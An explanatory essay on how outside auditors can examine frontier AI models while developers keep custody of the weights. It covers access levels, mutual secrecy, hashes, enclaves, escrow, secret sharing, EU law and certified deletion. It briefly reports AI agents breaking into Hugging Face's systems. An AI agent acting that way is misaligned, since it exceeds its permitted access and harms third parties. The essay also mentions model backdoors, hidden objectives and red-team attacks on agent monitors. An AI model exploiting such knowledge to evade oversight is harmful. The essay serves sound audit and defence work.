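# Letting outside auditors and other states check an AI model without handing it over

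## What a developer and an auditor each want to keep secret

In an AI audit, a party outside the organisation that built an AI model examines the model and usually the practices around it. The auditor may be a specialist firm, a university group, a regulator or, under an agreement between governments about AI, another state. Rules have begun to provide for such audits, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites two examples, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and an Illinois law, SB 315. A thorough audit seems to require access to the model itself, which is a computer file. Anyone who holds the file can make a copy that works just as well, and the owner may never find out. The auditor also wants to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who has read them can train the model to answer them.

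### The parts of a model

The core of a model is a long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjust each weight slightly so that the model's predictions improve. For example, a single unit of a network with two inputs and the weights 0.5 and −1 computes 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = −2 when given the inputs 2 and 3. The result depends on the input, while the weights stay the same. Engineers call such intermediate results activations. A large language model has billions of weights and computes new activations for every piece of text it reads or writes.

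This arithmetic produces a raw score, or logit, for every word that might come next. The inference code is the program that loads the weights, does the arithmetic, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a word. The weights do nothing without it, and they can behave quite differently under different code or behind a filter that blocks certain requests.

A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights, saved at one moment of training. Developers keep many of them, so "the model" can mean any of several files, including one from before the model was trained to refuse harmful requests. A checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

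An audit also involves files called evaluation artefacts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists test datasets, prompts, scoring rubrics, descriptions of method and logs of the model's outputs. Transcripts, which each record one exchange or task, are also evaluation artefacts. Some of these files belong to the auditor and some to the developer, and both kinds can be sensitive.

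### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for how much of a system an auditor can see come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. This can still show, before release, whether the model will explain how to make a weapon, which no document can show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. However, there are too many possible inputs to test them all. A model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as an odd phrase that switches it to different behaviour, and an auditor who can only ask questions has to find that phrase by chance.

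Grey-box access also lets an auditor see part of the model's internals, such as the probabilities of the possible next words or some of the activations. Suppose a model answers a question with one dangerous word in 1 case out of 10,000. An auditor who asks 100 times has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing that word, but an auditor who can see the probabilities can find it with a single query.

White-box access gives an auditor the model's weights, activations and gradients (numbers that show how much the output would shift if a given weight or input changed a little), and lets the auditor fine-tune the model, or train it further. Gradients let an auditor search methodically for a backdoor's trigger, and fine-tuning can bring out an ability that safety training has hidden but not removed. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box testing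 misses. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an experiment in which several teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The team with the weights and the training data found it, and the team with only a query interface did not. This is good evidence that deep access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from the weights and how much from the data.

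Researchers draw the borders between the levels differently. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues place it at a higher level. If an audit report gives only the colour of the box, readers therefore can't be sure what access the auditor had. The levels also leave out access to documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

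The same paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights. In its list of audit techniques, copying the weights is the only one that requires full white-box access. If that is right, an auditor gives up almost nothing by never holding the weights, provided someone can build an interface that is flexible enough and that both sides trust.

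How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and size. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the classifier's internals when the task was to estimate whether it treated two groups differently. Access was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who falsified the model's answers. When the task was to spot lies by four large language models, most of the gain came with the first hidden layer the auditor could see, and more access did not always help when the auditor had not been trained on that kind of lie. The first two results come from small classifiers built for the purpose, so they are a poor guide to the exact amounts needed for a frontier model, but they do suggest that more access is not always the best thing to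 ask for.

### Secrecy in both directions

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also states the developer's objection that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, based on a 2024 estimate, while someone who stole such a model would pay only to store it. A stolen model may also be dangerous, since anyone with the weights can train away its refusals and run it unmonitored.

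Bucknall and colleagues focus mainly on the auditor's secrets, which have received less attention. They went through a typical evaluation item by item and asked who would want to hide each one and who would need it.

| Held by | Item | Why the holder hides it | What the other side needs it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights and activations | Cost of training, theft, misuse | Stronger attacks on the model, study of its inner workings |
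| Developer | Architecture, training and sampling methods | Lead over competitors | Explaining the behaviour that tests bring out |
| Developer | Training data | Cost, personal data, copyright claims | Telling reasoning from recall, finding test questions the model has already seen |
| Developer | Exact model version | Hints about design, freedom to swap versions | Knowing that the result applies to the model people use |
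| Developer | Version without safeguards | Harm and embarrassment if it gets out | Measuring the most the model can do |
| Auditor | Test questions | Worthless after the developer trains on them, some hazardous in themselves | Assurance that the auditor stays within the agreed bounds |
| Auditor | Methods and scoring | The developer could aim at the score | The same assurance |

They also define the conflict precisely. Let H(D) be the set of things the developer hides and N(A) the set of things the auditor needs from the developer. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. The problem is mutual if H(A), the things the auditor hides, also overlaps with N(D), the things the developer needs from the auditor. A remedy for one overlap may then do nothing for the other or make it worse. For example, an auditor who works on the developer's machines never takes the weights away, but types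 the secret questions into a computer that the developer controls.

Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the danger to the auditor with Volkswagen, whose software detected emissions tests from the car's speed, steering wheel position, engine running time and air pressure, and changed the car's emissions accordingly. An AI developer would not need such software, because it normally knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Evaluators who use a query interface hosted by the developer have to take the developer's word that it isn't logging their queries. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one.

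Letting the developer watch an audit could make the audit more effective. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying, after an outside audit of one of its models, that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. They reply that the developer could give most of this help by sharing more information at the start, though the auditor would still have to rediscover some things. This reply is persuasive for test questions, because exposing them does lasting damage, but less so for general methods. The last two rows of their table also suggest that the developer could do without seeing the questions. It needs to know that the auditor is keeping to the agreement, and watching is just the easiest way to check. A double-blind evaluation, in which the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions, would have to provide that assurance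 another way.

Auditors have gained more access in 2026, but there has been less change in how their own work is kept secret from developers. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data according to the needs of each assessment. These assessors work inside the company, which brings them closer to the model but also exposes their work to the developer. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described talks between AI companies and evaluators that included a proposal for company employees to observe the visiting teams. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it remains unclear how to balance useful access against the risks of theft and disclosure.

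### Hashes, signatures and encryption

Nearly every technical proposal for easing this conflict uses three standard tools of cryptography.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any practical size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one. A reader can't recover the file from its hash except by guessing the contents and hashing the guess, which is easy if the file holds only "yes" or "no". A developer can therefore publish the hash of a weights file in January, and an auditor who is given a file in June can check that it is the same one. A hash published in advance like this is called a commitment. It lets the auditor detect any change to the file, but not whether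 the change affects the model's behaviour. Changing the last digit of one weight gives a completely different hash, though no user would notice any difference in the model.

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret number, the private key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. To sign the number 4, the signer raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check this signature by raising 16 to the 3rd power and dividing by 33, which leaves the original message, 4, as the remainder. If someone changes the message to 5, the check still gives 4, so the two no longer match. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the private key from the public one. An auditor who signs "62 of 100 correct" can be sure that no one will change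 it to 82 unnoticed, although the signature doesn't prove that the score was accurate in the first place.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Suppose the secret is 4071 and the key is 8356. Adding them digit by digit and dropping the tens gives 2327. Someone with the key can subtract it the same way to recover 4071, but to anyone else, every four-digit number is equally likely to be the secret. Encryption protects weights or test questions well while they are stored or sent. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model in the ordinary way, and whoever controls the machine can then read them, along with any questions that arrive. Enclaves, parts of a processor that encrypt data so that the machine's operator can't read it, are designed to prevent this.

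### Four questions for the auditor

Before anyone else relies on a test result, the auditor must be able to say whether the model was the right one, whether the agreed test ran on it, what leaked, and whether anything is missing.

An auditor may test a different model from the one the public uses, even if the developer is honest. In deliberate substitution, a developer shows the auditor a cautious version and sells a more obliging one. But a developer may also just keep working on the model while it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change so much during a four-week evaluation that the released version is no longer the one the evaluators saw. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that each version could carry an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. The auditor would still need a reason to believe that the identifier was attached to the right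 file.

Even if the right file is on the machine, the answers that reach the auditor may come from somewhere else. Goyal and colleagues simulated such a falsification, in which the developer responded to one query with the model's answer to a different input. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says a strength of black-box tests is that their results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, but that is true only if the developer passes on the real outputs.

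An audit can expose the secrets of both the developer and the auditor. Word probabilities spare an auditor thousands of repeated queries, but they also let an outsider calculate the width of a model's internal layers, as Charnock and colleagues note. The developer, in turn, may log every question the auditor sends through its interface.

The last question is the hardest, because a hash or a signature can be used to verify only a file that someone has produced. Brundage and colleagues call the challenge of confirming that the developer has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision the completeness problem. Some gaps result from the terms of the visit. None of OpenAI's four new assessors can read the company's internal message channels, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*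 (2026). Other gaps stay hidden unless the auditor notices them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. Reuters reported that it took six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

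## Custody, possession and access

How much an auditor can check depends on who controls the model's files during the audit. Custody of a file is the power to decide whether anyone uses it, copies it or passes it on. Possession means holding the bits, on a disk or in a computer's memory. Access is the ability to learn something from the file, with or without holding it.

Someone holding a paper document can usually read it, copy it and lock it away. With digital files, encryption and remote queries allow different parties to hold these powers. A cloud company that stores a developer's encrypted weights possesses them, but without the key it can learn little more than the size of the file. If the developer keeps the only key, it has custody of the weights without possessing that copy. An auditor who sends questions to a model over a network has access without possession.

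Custody in this sense is a practical power, not a legal right. A contract that forbids copying lets the developer sue afterwards, but whoever holds a readable file can still copy it. Custody also has to be determined separately for each copy. A developer that sends an auditor a readable file keeps its own working copy but no longer has sole control over what happens to the model. Likewise, the auditor loses sole control over its secret questions once they are on the developer's computer.

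Extensive access can come close to possession. An outsider who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, so a developer can keep custody of the weights and still lose part of their value. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, therefore lists "capability reconstruction" separately from theft of the model. Its seven risks also include stolen credentials and access that persists.

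### Six ways to arrange an audit

The table applies these terms to six arrangements. The developer keeps its original in all of them, so the second column covers only other parties.

| Arrangement | Who else can make a usable copy of the weights | Who can stop the audit | What each side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through an API | Nobody | Developer | Auditor: the answers, but not which model gave them. Developer: every query |
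| Auditor's staff on the developer's premises and hardware | Nobody, unless a visitor defeats the security | Developer | Auditor: the code, records and runs it may see. Developer: what the visitors do on its systems |
| Encrypted copy on the auditor's machines, with a conditional key | Nobody, unless the software or the chip fails | Either side | Both: which software received the key |
| Readable copy in escrow | Escrow agent | Escrow agent | Agent: that the file matches the one deposited. Auditor and developer: what the agent lets them see |
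| Jointly run facility | Neither side alone | Either side | Both: the machines and software, as far as they can inspect them |
| Plain file handed over | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor: anything about that file. Developer: almost nothing about its use |

An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. An auditor who tests a model this way needs only a password-like key. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, says it guards such access by requiring staff to log in through a private network, checking every request on an internal server, and letting researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see. In August 2026 METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, for public models, and had later probed its publicly reachable systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.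 A developer can cancel a stolen key, leaving the thief with only the answers already collected, but it cannot cut off a thief's use of stolen weights in this way.

An API can also offer some grey-box and white-box tools, an arrangement that Charnock and colleagues call "structured access". But the developer still controls how much the auditor can do. For example, if the auditor has only the commercial service, query limits may prevent statistically significant results. The auditor's questions also end up on the developer's machines. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that existing methods of outside evaluation are particularly poor at protecting the evaluator's privacy.

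Working on the developer's premises gives auditors access to more, including code, internal records and the people who built the model. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for these visits, such as accounts that expire automatically, rooms for reading documents, escorts and logs of every file opened. These measures protect files better than knowledge, because an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally reveal to one what another has learned. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

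### Anthropic's terms for METR

The closest access of this kind that an AI company has announced began in October 2026, when Anthropic started to give a METR team "employee-like access", according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes a team of six with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

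Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. News reports differ on whether METR can see everything that Anthropic may keep out of print. The longer Reuters report says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, which suggests that METR can't see them at all. A shorter version, also on CNA, and the UA.News report say that Anthropic may remove these categories from publications. The difference matters most for architecture, since an evaluator who has seen the design can use it to interpret a test even if the published report omits it.

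Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR, the only evaluator so far in the highest tier, has similar publication rights but broader access.

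METR's access does not give it custody of the weights, and Anthropic could end the work by closing six accounts. Because the METR team uses Anthropic's hardware, Anthropic may also possess METR's notes and test questions, and whoever administers a laptop can usually read what is on it.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 set narrower terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". OpenAI can withhold information from them for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees they may speak to, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. Apollo can't publish what it learns in those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.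 If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's internal alignment tests.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

A developer can also let the auditor hold the file and keep control of the key. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in hardware-isolated environments, released an open specification for doing this called the Weight Custody Manifest. It has businesses in mind that want to run a confidential model on their own machines, but an auditor could take the customer's place. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains the process, which runs roughly as follows:

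1. The developer encrypts the weights and writes a manifest, a file that identifies them and sets the conditions for unlocking them. The conditions include a list of approved "measurements", which are fingerprints of the software allowed to run the model. The developer and a custodian, who operates the key-release service, both sign the policy.
2. The auditor's machine starts the software inside an enclave and asks the service for a challenge, a value that the service will accept only once.
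3. The machine returns signed evidence, known as an attestation, of which software is running in the enclave. The evidence includes the challenge and a temporary public key.
4. The service checks the manifest, the signatures and the measurement. It also checks that the evidence is fresh and that nobody has revoked the approval.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so that only the enclave that supplied the evidence can read it. Someone who passes on another machine's valid evidence gets a key that they can't open.
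6. The enclave unlocks the weights and answers queries. It must renew its permission at set intervals, and if the permission lapses, it must stop and erase the key.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar sequence for its own hardware, in which the model provider releases the key only to an approved software image on approved hardware.

In such a scheme the auditor has possession, the developer and the custodian share custody, and the auditor gets whatever access the approved software allows. The auditor can copy the encrypted file, but the copies are useless without a key. The auditor can also switch off the machine, and the custodian can refuse to renew permission. The secret questions could stay on the auditor's premises, provided the approved software doesn't send them out. The auditor would need to check that software as carefully as the developer does, because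 OPAQUE designed the scheme to protect the model from the customer, not to protect the customer.

Siddique warns that a measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program can export the weights, an attested copy can too. He also says that the code in the published kit can't by itself show that a real machine has erased the key from its memory.

The public demonstration tests very little of the hardware protection. It released a key when the measurement was on the approved list and refused when the measurement had changed, but the evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and no enclave or model was involved. The makers' own 91 accompanying tests all passed, but they don't cover the cryptographic checks for graphics processors. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports OPAQUE's claim that it also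 ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 processor and on AMD and Intel servers. That would be better evidence, but it too comes from the maker. A more basic limit, also noted in the article, is that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. Researchers have documented physical attacks of this kind, and an auditor who has the machine in its own building has plenty of opportunity to try one.

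### Escrow, joint facilities and plain copies

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and releases it only on conditions that the other parties have agreed on. Software companies have long deposited source code with an escrow agent so that a customer can obtain it if the supplier goes bankrupt. An agent who held a readable copy of a model could keep one version fixed for the whole audit and continue the tests even if the developer changed its mind. However, the agent could copy the weights, and keeping them in another place would increase the risk of theft.

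An agent who holds only a key poses less risk. The custodian in the Weight Custody Manifest is close to such an agent, although the developer and the custodian still have to decide who can overrule whom. The developer can withhold the key if it owns the release service, whereas ownership by an outside body gives the auditor some protection against a sudden withdrawal, at least until the next renewal.

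Secret sharing, a technique that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, could divide this power more exactly. Suppose the key is 7. The developer draws the line y = 7 + 3x and notes its height at three points: 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3. The developer keeps the first point, the auditor gets the second and the escrow agent the third. Any two of them can work out the slope and follow the line back to x = 0, where its height is 7. The auditor and the agent, for example, see that the line rises by 3 with each step, so they subtract two steps from 13. One point alone is compatible with every possible key. (Real systems use much larger numbers and work with remainders.)

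This two-of-three rule prevents the auditor from opening the weights alone without letting the developer block the audit. The parties would have to test the shares when they deposit the file, since a dishonest developer could hand out shares that produce the wrong key. They should also combine the shares only inside an enclave, because anyone with both the key and the encrypted file can make a readable copy. Even then, the auditor and the agent can together open the weights against the developer's wishes. Requiring all three shares would remove that risk, but the developer could then block the audit by withdrawing.

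In a jointly run facility, both sides inspect the machines and control the doors, and nobody removes equipment alone. Either side can stop the audit by leaving, but the other will know exactly when that happened, whereas a refusal to answer an API query is easier to pass off as a technical fault. A joint facility costs more than the other arrangements, and both sides still have to trust the makers of any chips they can't fully inspect.

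An auditor has the most freedom with a plain copy of the model, because it can run any test, repeat it later and keep its questions private. But the developer permanently loses custody, because it can't know that every copy has been returned. Developers who publish their models' weights have already given up custody, and anyone can audit the published file without permission. However, an auditor can't tell from the file which version a company runs on its own servers, or which filters the company uses with it.

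### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest legal power to examine a model. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model when information from the provider is not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate serious risks across the Union. It can appoint independent experts and request access through APIs or other suitable technical means, including source code. Under Article 101, a provider that fails to give access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these fines to start in August 2026. Article 92 doesn't mention transferring weights. The phrase about other technical means could perhaps cover white-box tests on the developer's machines, but reading it as a duty to hand over the weights would be a considerable stretch.

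Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise "appropriate" access, information and time to the evaluators they bring in. "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They propose black-box access with minimal information for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for the largest changes or when a release decision depends on the result. This reading of the code is unofficial. Even white-box access, the highest level they propose, can be given through an interface that keeps the weights with the developer.

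The length of access also needs to be defined, because an evaluator with full technical access may still learn little if it runs out of time to build and correct its tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest category in their own scheme exceeds 20 working days.

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company can evidently work with evaluators without giving them a copy of its model. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi finds it plausible that the assessments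 fulfil the accord but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September.

### Whether access on the developer's terms is enough

Two exercises listed by METR are good practical evidence that auditors can find serious problems while the developer keeps custody. In these 2026 exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, and neither required the evaluator to take the model's weights. An auditor who did take them would have to protect them from the same thieves who threaten the developer, probably with a smaller security budget.

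The objection is that a developer who can withdraw access can also shape the audit. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, and that Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. If the sources are right, Anthropic's change was welcome, but the company could reverse it just as quickly. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say over much of what the assessors examine. OpenAI said in a statement to the American broadcaster NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that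 assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The objection is sound, but handing over the weights would solve only part of the problem. An auditor with its own copy could finish its tests after a dispute and repeat them months later. Charnock and colleagues consider stable access to the same version important for replication. The developer could provide that access by promising to keep a checkpoint available or by placing a share of the key in escrow. A copy of the weights would not help with the critics' other complaints, which concern approved lists of employees, internal messages, redactions and the choice of evaluator.

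Published terms would help more with these complaints. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose the nature of their access. Disclosure lets readers judge how much weight to give the conclusions, though it can't replace evidence that the developer has withheld. Developers can ignore the letter because it has no legal force.

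Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison holds for daily access, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners because their authority comes from the law, whereas METR's comes from an agreement with the company it examines. Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission power closer to a bank examiner's, and the weights can stay where they are.

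## Return, deletion and counting of perfect copies

A developer that lends an auditor a laptop can tell when the laptop comes back. If the developer lends a plain copy of its model, the return of the drive proves very little, because the auditor may have copied the contents first. The argument has four premises:

1. A copy works exactly like the original.
2. Making a copy is cheap.
3. Copying leaves no mark on the file, whose hash is the same before and after.
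4. Inspecting one machine can't show that no copy exists on another.

Once another party has held a plain file, nobody can verify that the party has returned or deleted every copy. The auditor can wipe a disk while the developer watches, but this shows only that one copy is gone. Inspectors can't verify the total number of copies either. If they find three, they know there are at least three, but no search can rule out more.

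A model with 744 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 744 gigabytes, or 5,952 gigabits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy it in about ten minutes. Running the copy requires at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, but an auditor who can test a plain copy already has the hardware to use one.

The premise about marks holds even though computers often log what users do with files, because whoever controls the machine can edit the log or connect the disk to another machine that doesn't keep one.

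Cryptographers regard it as obvious that returning or deleting a file doesn't prove that no copy was kept. Bartusek, Goyal and colleagues, in *Software with Certified Deletion*, imagine a developer, Alice, who rents a program to Bob. Whatever she sends him, he can copy it and keep using the copy after certifying that he deleted the program. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare an encrypted file with a locked safe. If Bob returns the safe before he gets the key, Alice knows that he can't read what is inside, even if he gets the key later. If she sends him an encrypted file instead, he can return it and keep an identical copy.

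An honest auditor may well delete the file as promised, but would have difficulty proving it. A developer may reasonably rely on the promise when a leak would do little harm. When a leak would do a lot of harm, the developer needs more than a promise, and guarding one place is easier than counting copies. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it is difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use, because the monitor has to know about all of them. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and watching it closely.

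### Split samples in chemical-weapons inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can examine sensitive material without having to trust the inspected state completely. The state's representatives usually take a sample while the inspectors watch, and the state may keep a portion, in practice under seal. If the inspectors send material away for analysis, at least two approved laboratories must examine it and return whatever they don't use. If the two sides later disagree about the result, they can test the sealed portion.

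This works because there is only so much material. Suppose the inspectors take 10 grams, leave 4 with the state and send 3 to each of two laboratories. A laboratory that uses 1 gram has to return 2, and a missing gram shows up on the scales. An auditor who receives 744 gigabytes can return 744 gigabytes and still have 744 gigabytes. The developer can't hand over a small sample either. A drop from a well-mixed tank has the same composition as the rest, but a thousandth of a model's weights can't do anything useful. (What a chemist learns is as hard to return as a file. A laboratory that has worked out a secret formula can't give it back.)

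A hash of the tested checkpoint serves the same purpose as the sealed portion of a chemical sample, and works better because it can't decay. If both sides keep the hash, they can settle a later dispute about which file was tested. Someone still has to store the checkpoint itself.

Perfect copying also makes some parts of an audit easier. Ten auditors can test the same model at the same time, and each can check the hash. A chemical analysis uses up part of the sample, but an auditor who trains away a model's refusals spoils only one copy and can load a fresh one minutes later. Another team can then repeat the test from the same starting point. The developer can provide all of these benefits and keep custody of the copies by making them in its own data centre. It should guard the altered copies at least as closely as the original, since a version without refusals is more dangerous.

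### Destroying the key

Any way around the argument has to make one of its premises false. Encryption does this by making copies unusable without the key. With the conditional key release described earlier, the enclave erases its key when the audit ends, which disables all the encrypted copies at once without anyone having to find them.

However, a key is also a file, and a typical one has only 256 bits, which a person can write down as 64 characters. If the auditor has ever held the key in readable form, the developer can't verify that it was deleted, just as it couldn't for the weights. Destroying the key therefore helps only if the key and the decrypted weights never left hardware that the developer trusts. The developer must also destroy or guard its own copy of the key, because anyone who stole it, even ten years later, could decrypt any copy of the weights that the auditor had kept.

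The encryption also has to last. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, warn that a future leak of the key or an advance in codebreaking could expose the data. The message that delivers the key to the enclave may be the weakest point. If the sender encrypts it with a common public-key method such as RSA, an auditor who records the message could open it with a powerful enough quantum computer. Newer methods are designed to resist such computers, but researchers have had less time to look for flaws in them.

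### Proofs of secure erasure

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes protocols that let a device prove to a remote verifier that it has overwritten everything in its memory. They are useful for small connected devices, for example when a device changes owner or may contain malicious software.

The simplest way to check that a device has deleted its data is to fill its memory with something else. Suppose a device has room for eight digits. The verifier sends it eight random digits and then asks for an answer that depends on all of them. If the device has secretly kept two of its old digits, it has room for only six of the new ones. It must guess the other two, and has 1 chance in 100 of being right. A larger device that kept a thousand old digits would have practically no chance. The method is slow but possible on a large machine. At 10 gigabits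 a second, a verifier could fill 4 terabytes in just under an hour.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares working versions of several protocols. DFKP erases the full memory and has a formal security proof. KK requires less computation but erases only a small fraction of the memory, so it would be of little use for deleting a model's weights, which could be stored in the part that isn't erased.

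The verifier has to know how much memory the machine has, since the test would miss a hidden drive. Most protocols also require the machine to be isolated, because it could otherwise pass the task to a second computer and give the right answer without erasing anything. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols with proofs that they are secure against outside helpers, as long as communication with the helpers is relatively slow.

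Even a perfect proof of erasure shows only that the machine is empty now, and the auditor may have copied the weights before erasing them. The proof therefore adds almost nothing on a machine that the auditor controlled alone. It is most useful in a jointly run facility, where both sides have watched the machine since before the weights arrived. If they are confident that nothing has left it, the proof lets them remove or reuse the hardware.

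### Fingerprints that trace a leak

A developer can try to find out who leaked a copy, rather than prevent copying, by planting a different mark, called a fingerprint, in each one. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) illustrates this with a distributor that sends a film to reviewers before release. The distributor hides a different codeword in each reviewer's copy, placing one letter in each chosen scene. If the film appears online, the codeword identifies the source copy.

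In a language model, the mark can be a secret question that the developer has trained the model to answer oddly. Suppose auditor A's copy gives odd answers to questions 1 and 2, B's to questions 2 and 3, and C's to questions 1 and 3. If a model on an unknown server answers 2 and 3 oddly but not 1, it probably came from B.

Recipients can try to confuse the developer by combining their copies. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme designed to resist this. The scheme achieved nearly perfect detection against groups of three once it used more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, with about 500 in each copy. However, the developer usually cannot identify the whole group, because its members can leak one person's copy unchanged.

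How well fingerprints last depends on how hard someone tries to remove them. Those in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save space, and most also survived further training on two datasets. But in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) defeated ten recent schemes with attacks tailored to their weaknesses, while keeping the models useful. Their results are a better guide to what a determined thief could do, though they don't rule out a stronger future scheme. *ZK-Trace* (2026) distinguishes between proving who owns a model, identifying who received it and surviving changes to it, so success at one doesn't imply success at the others.

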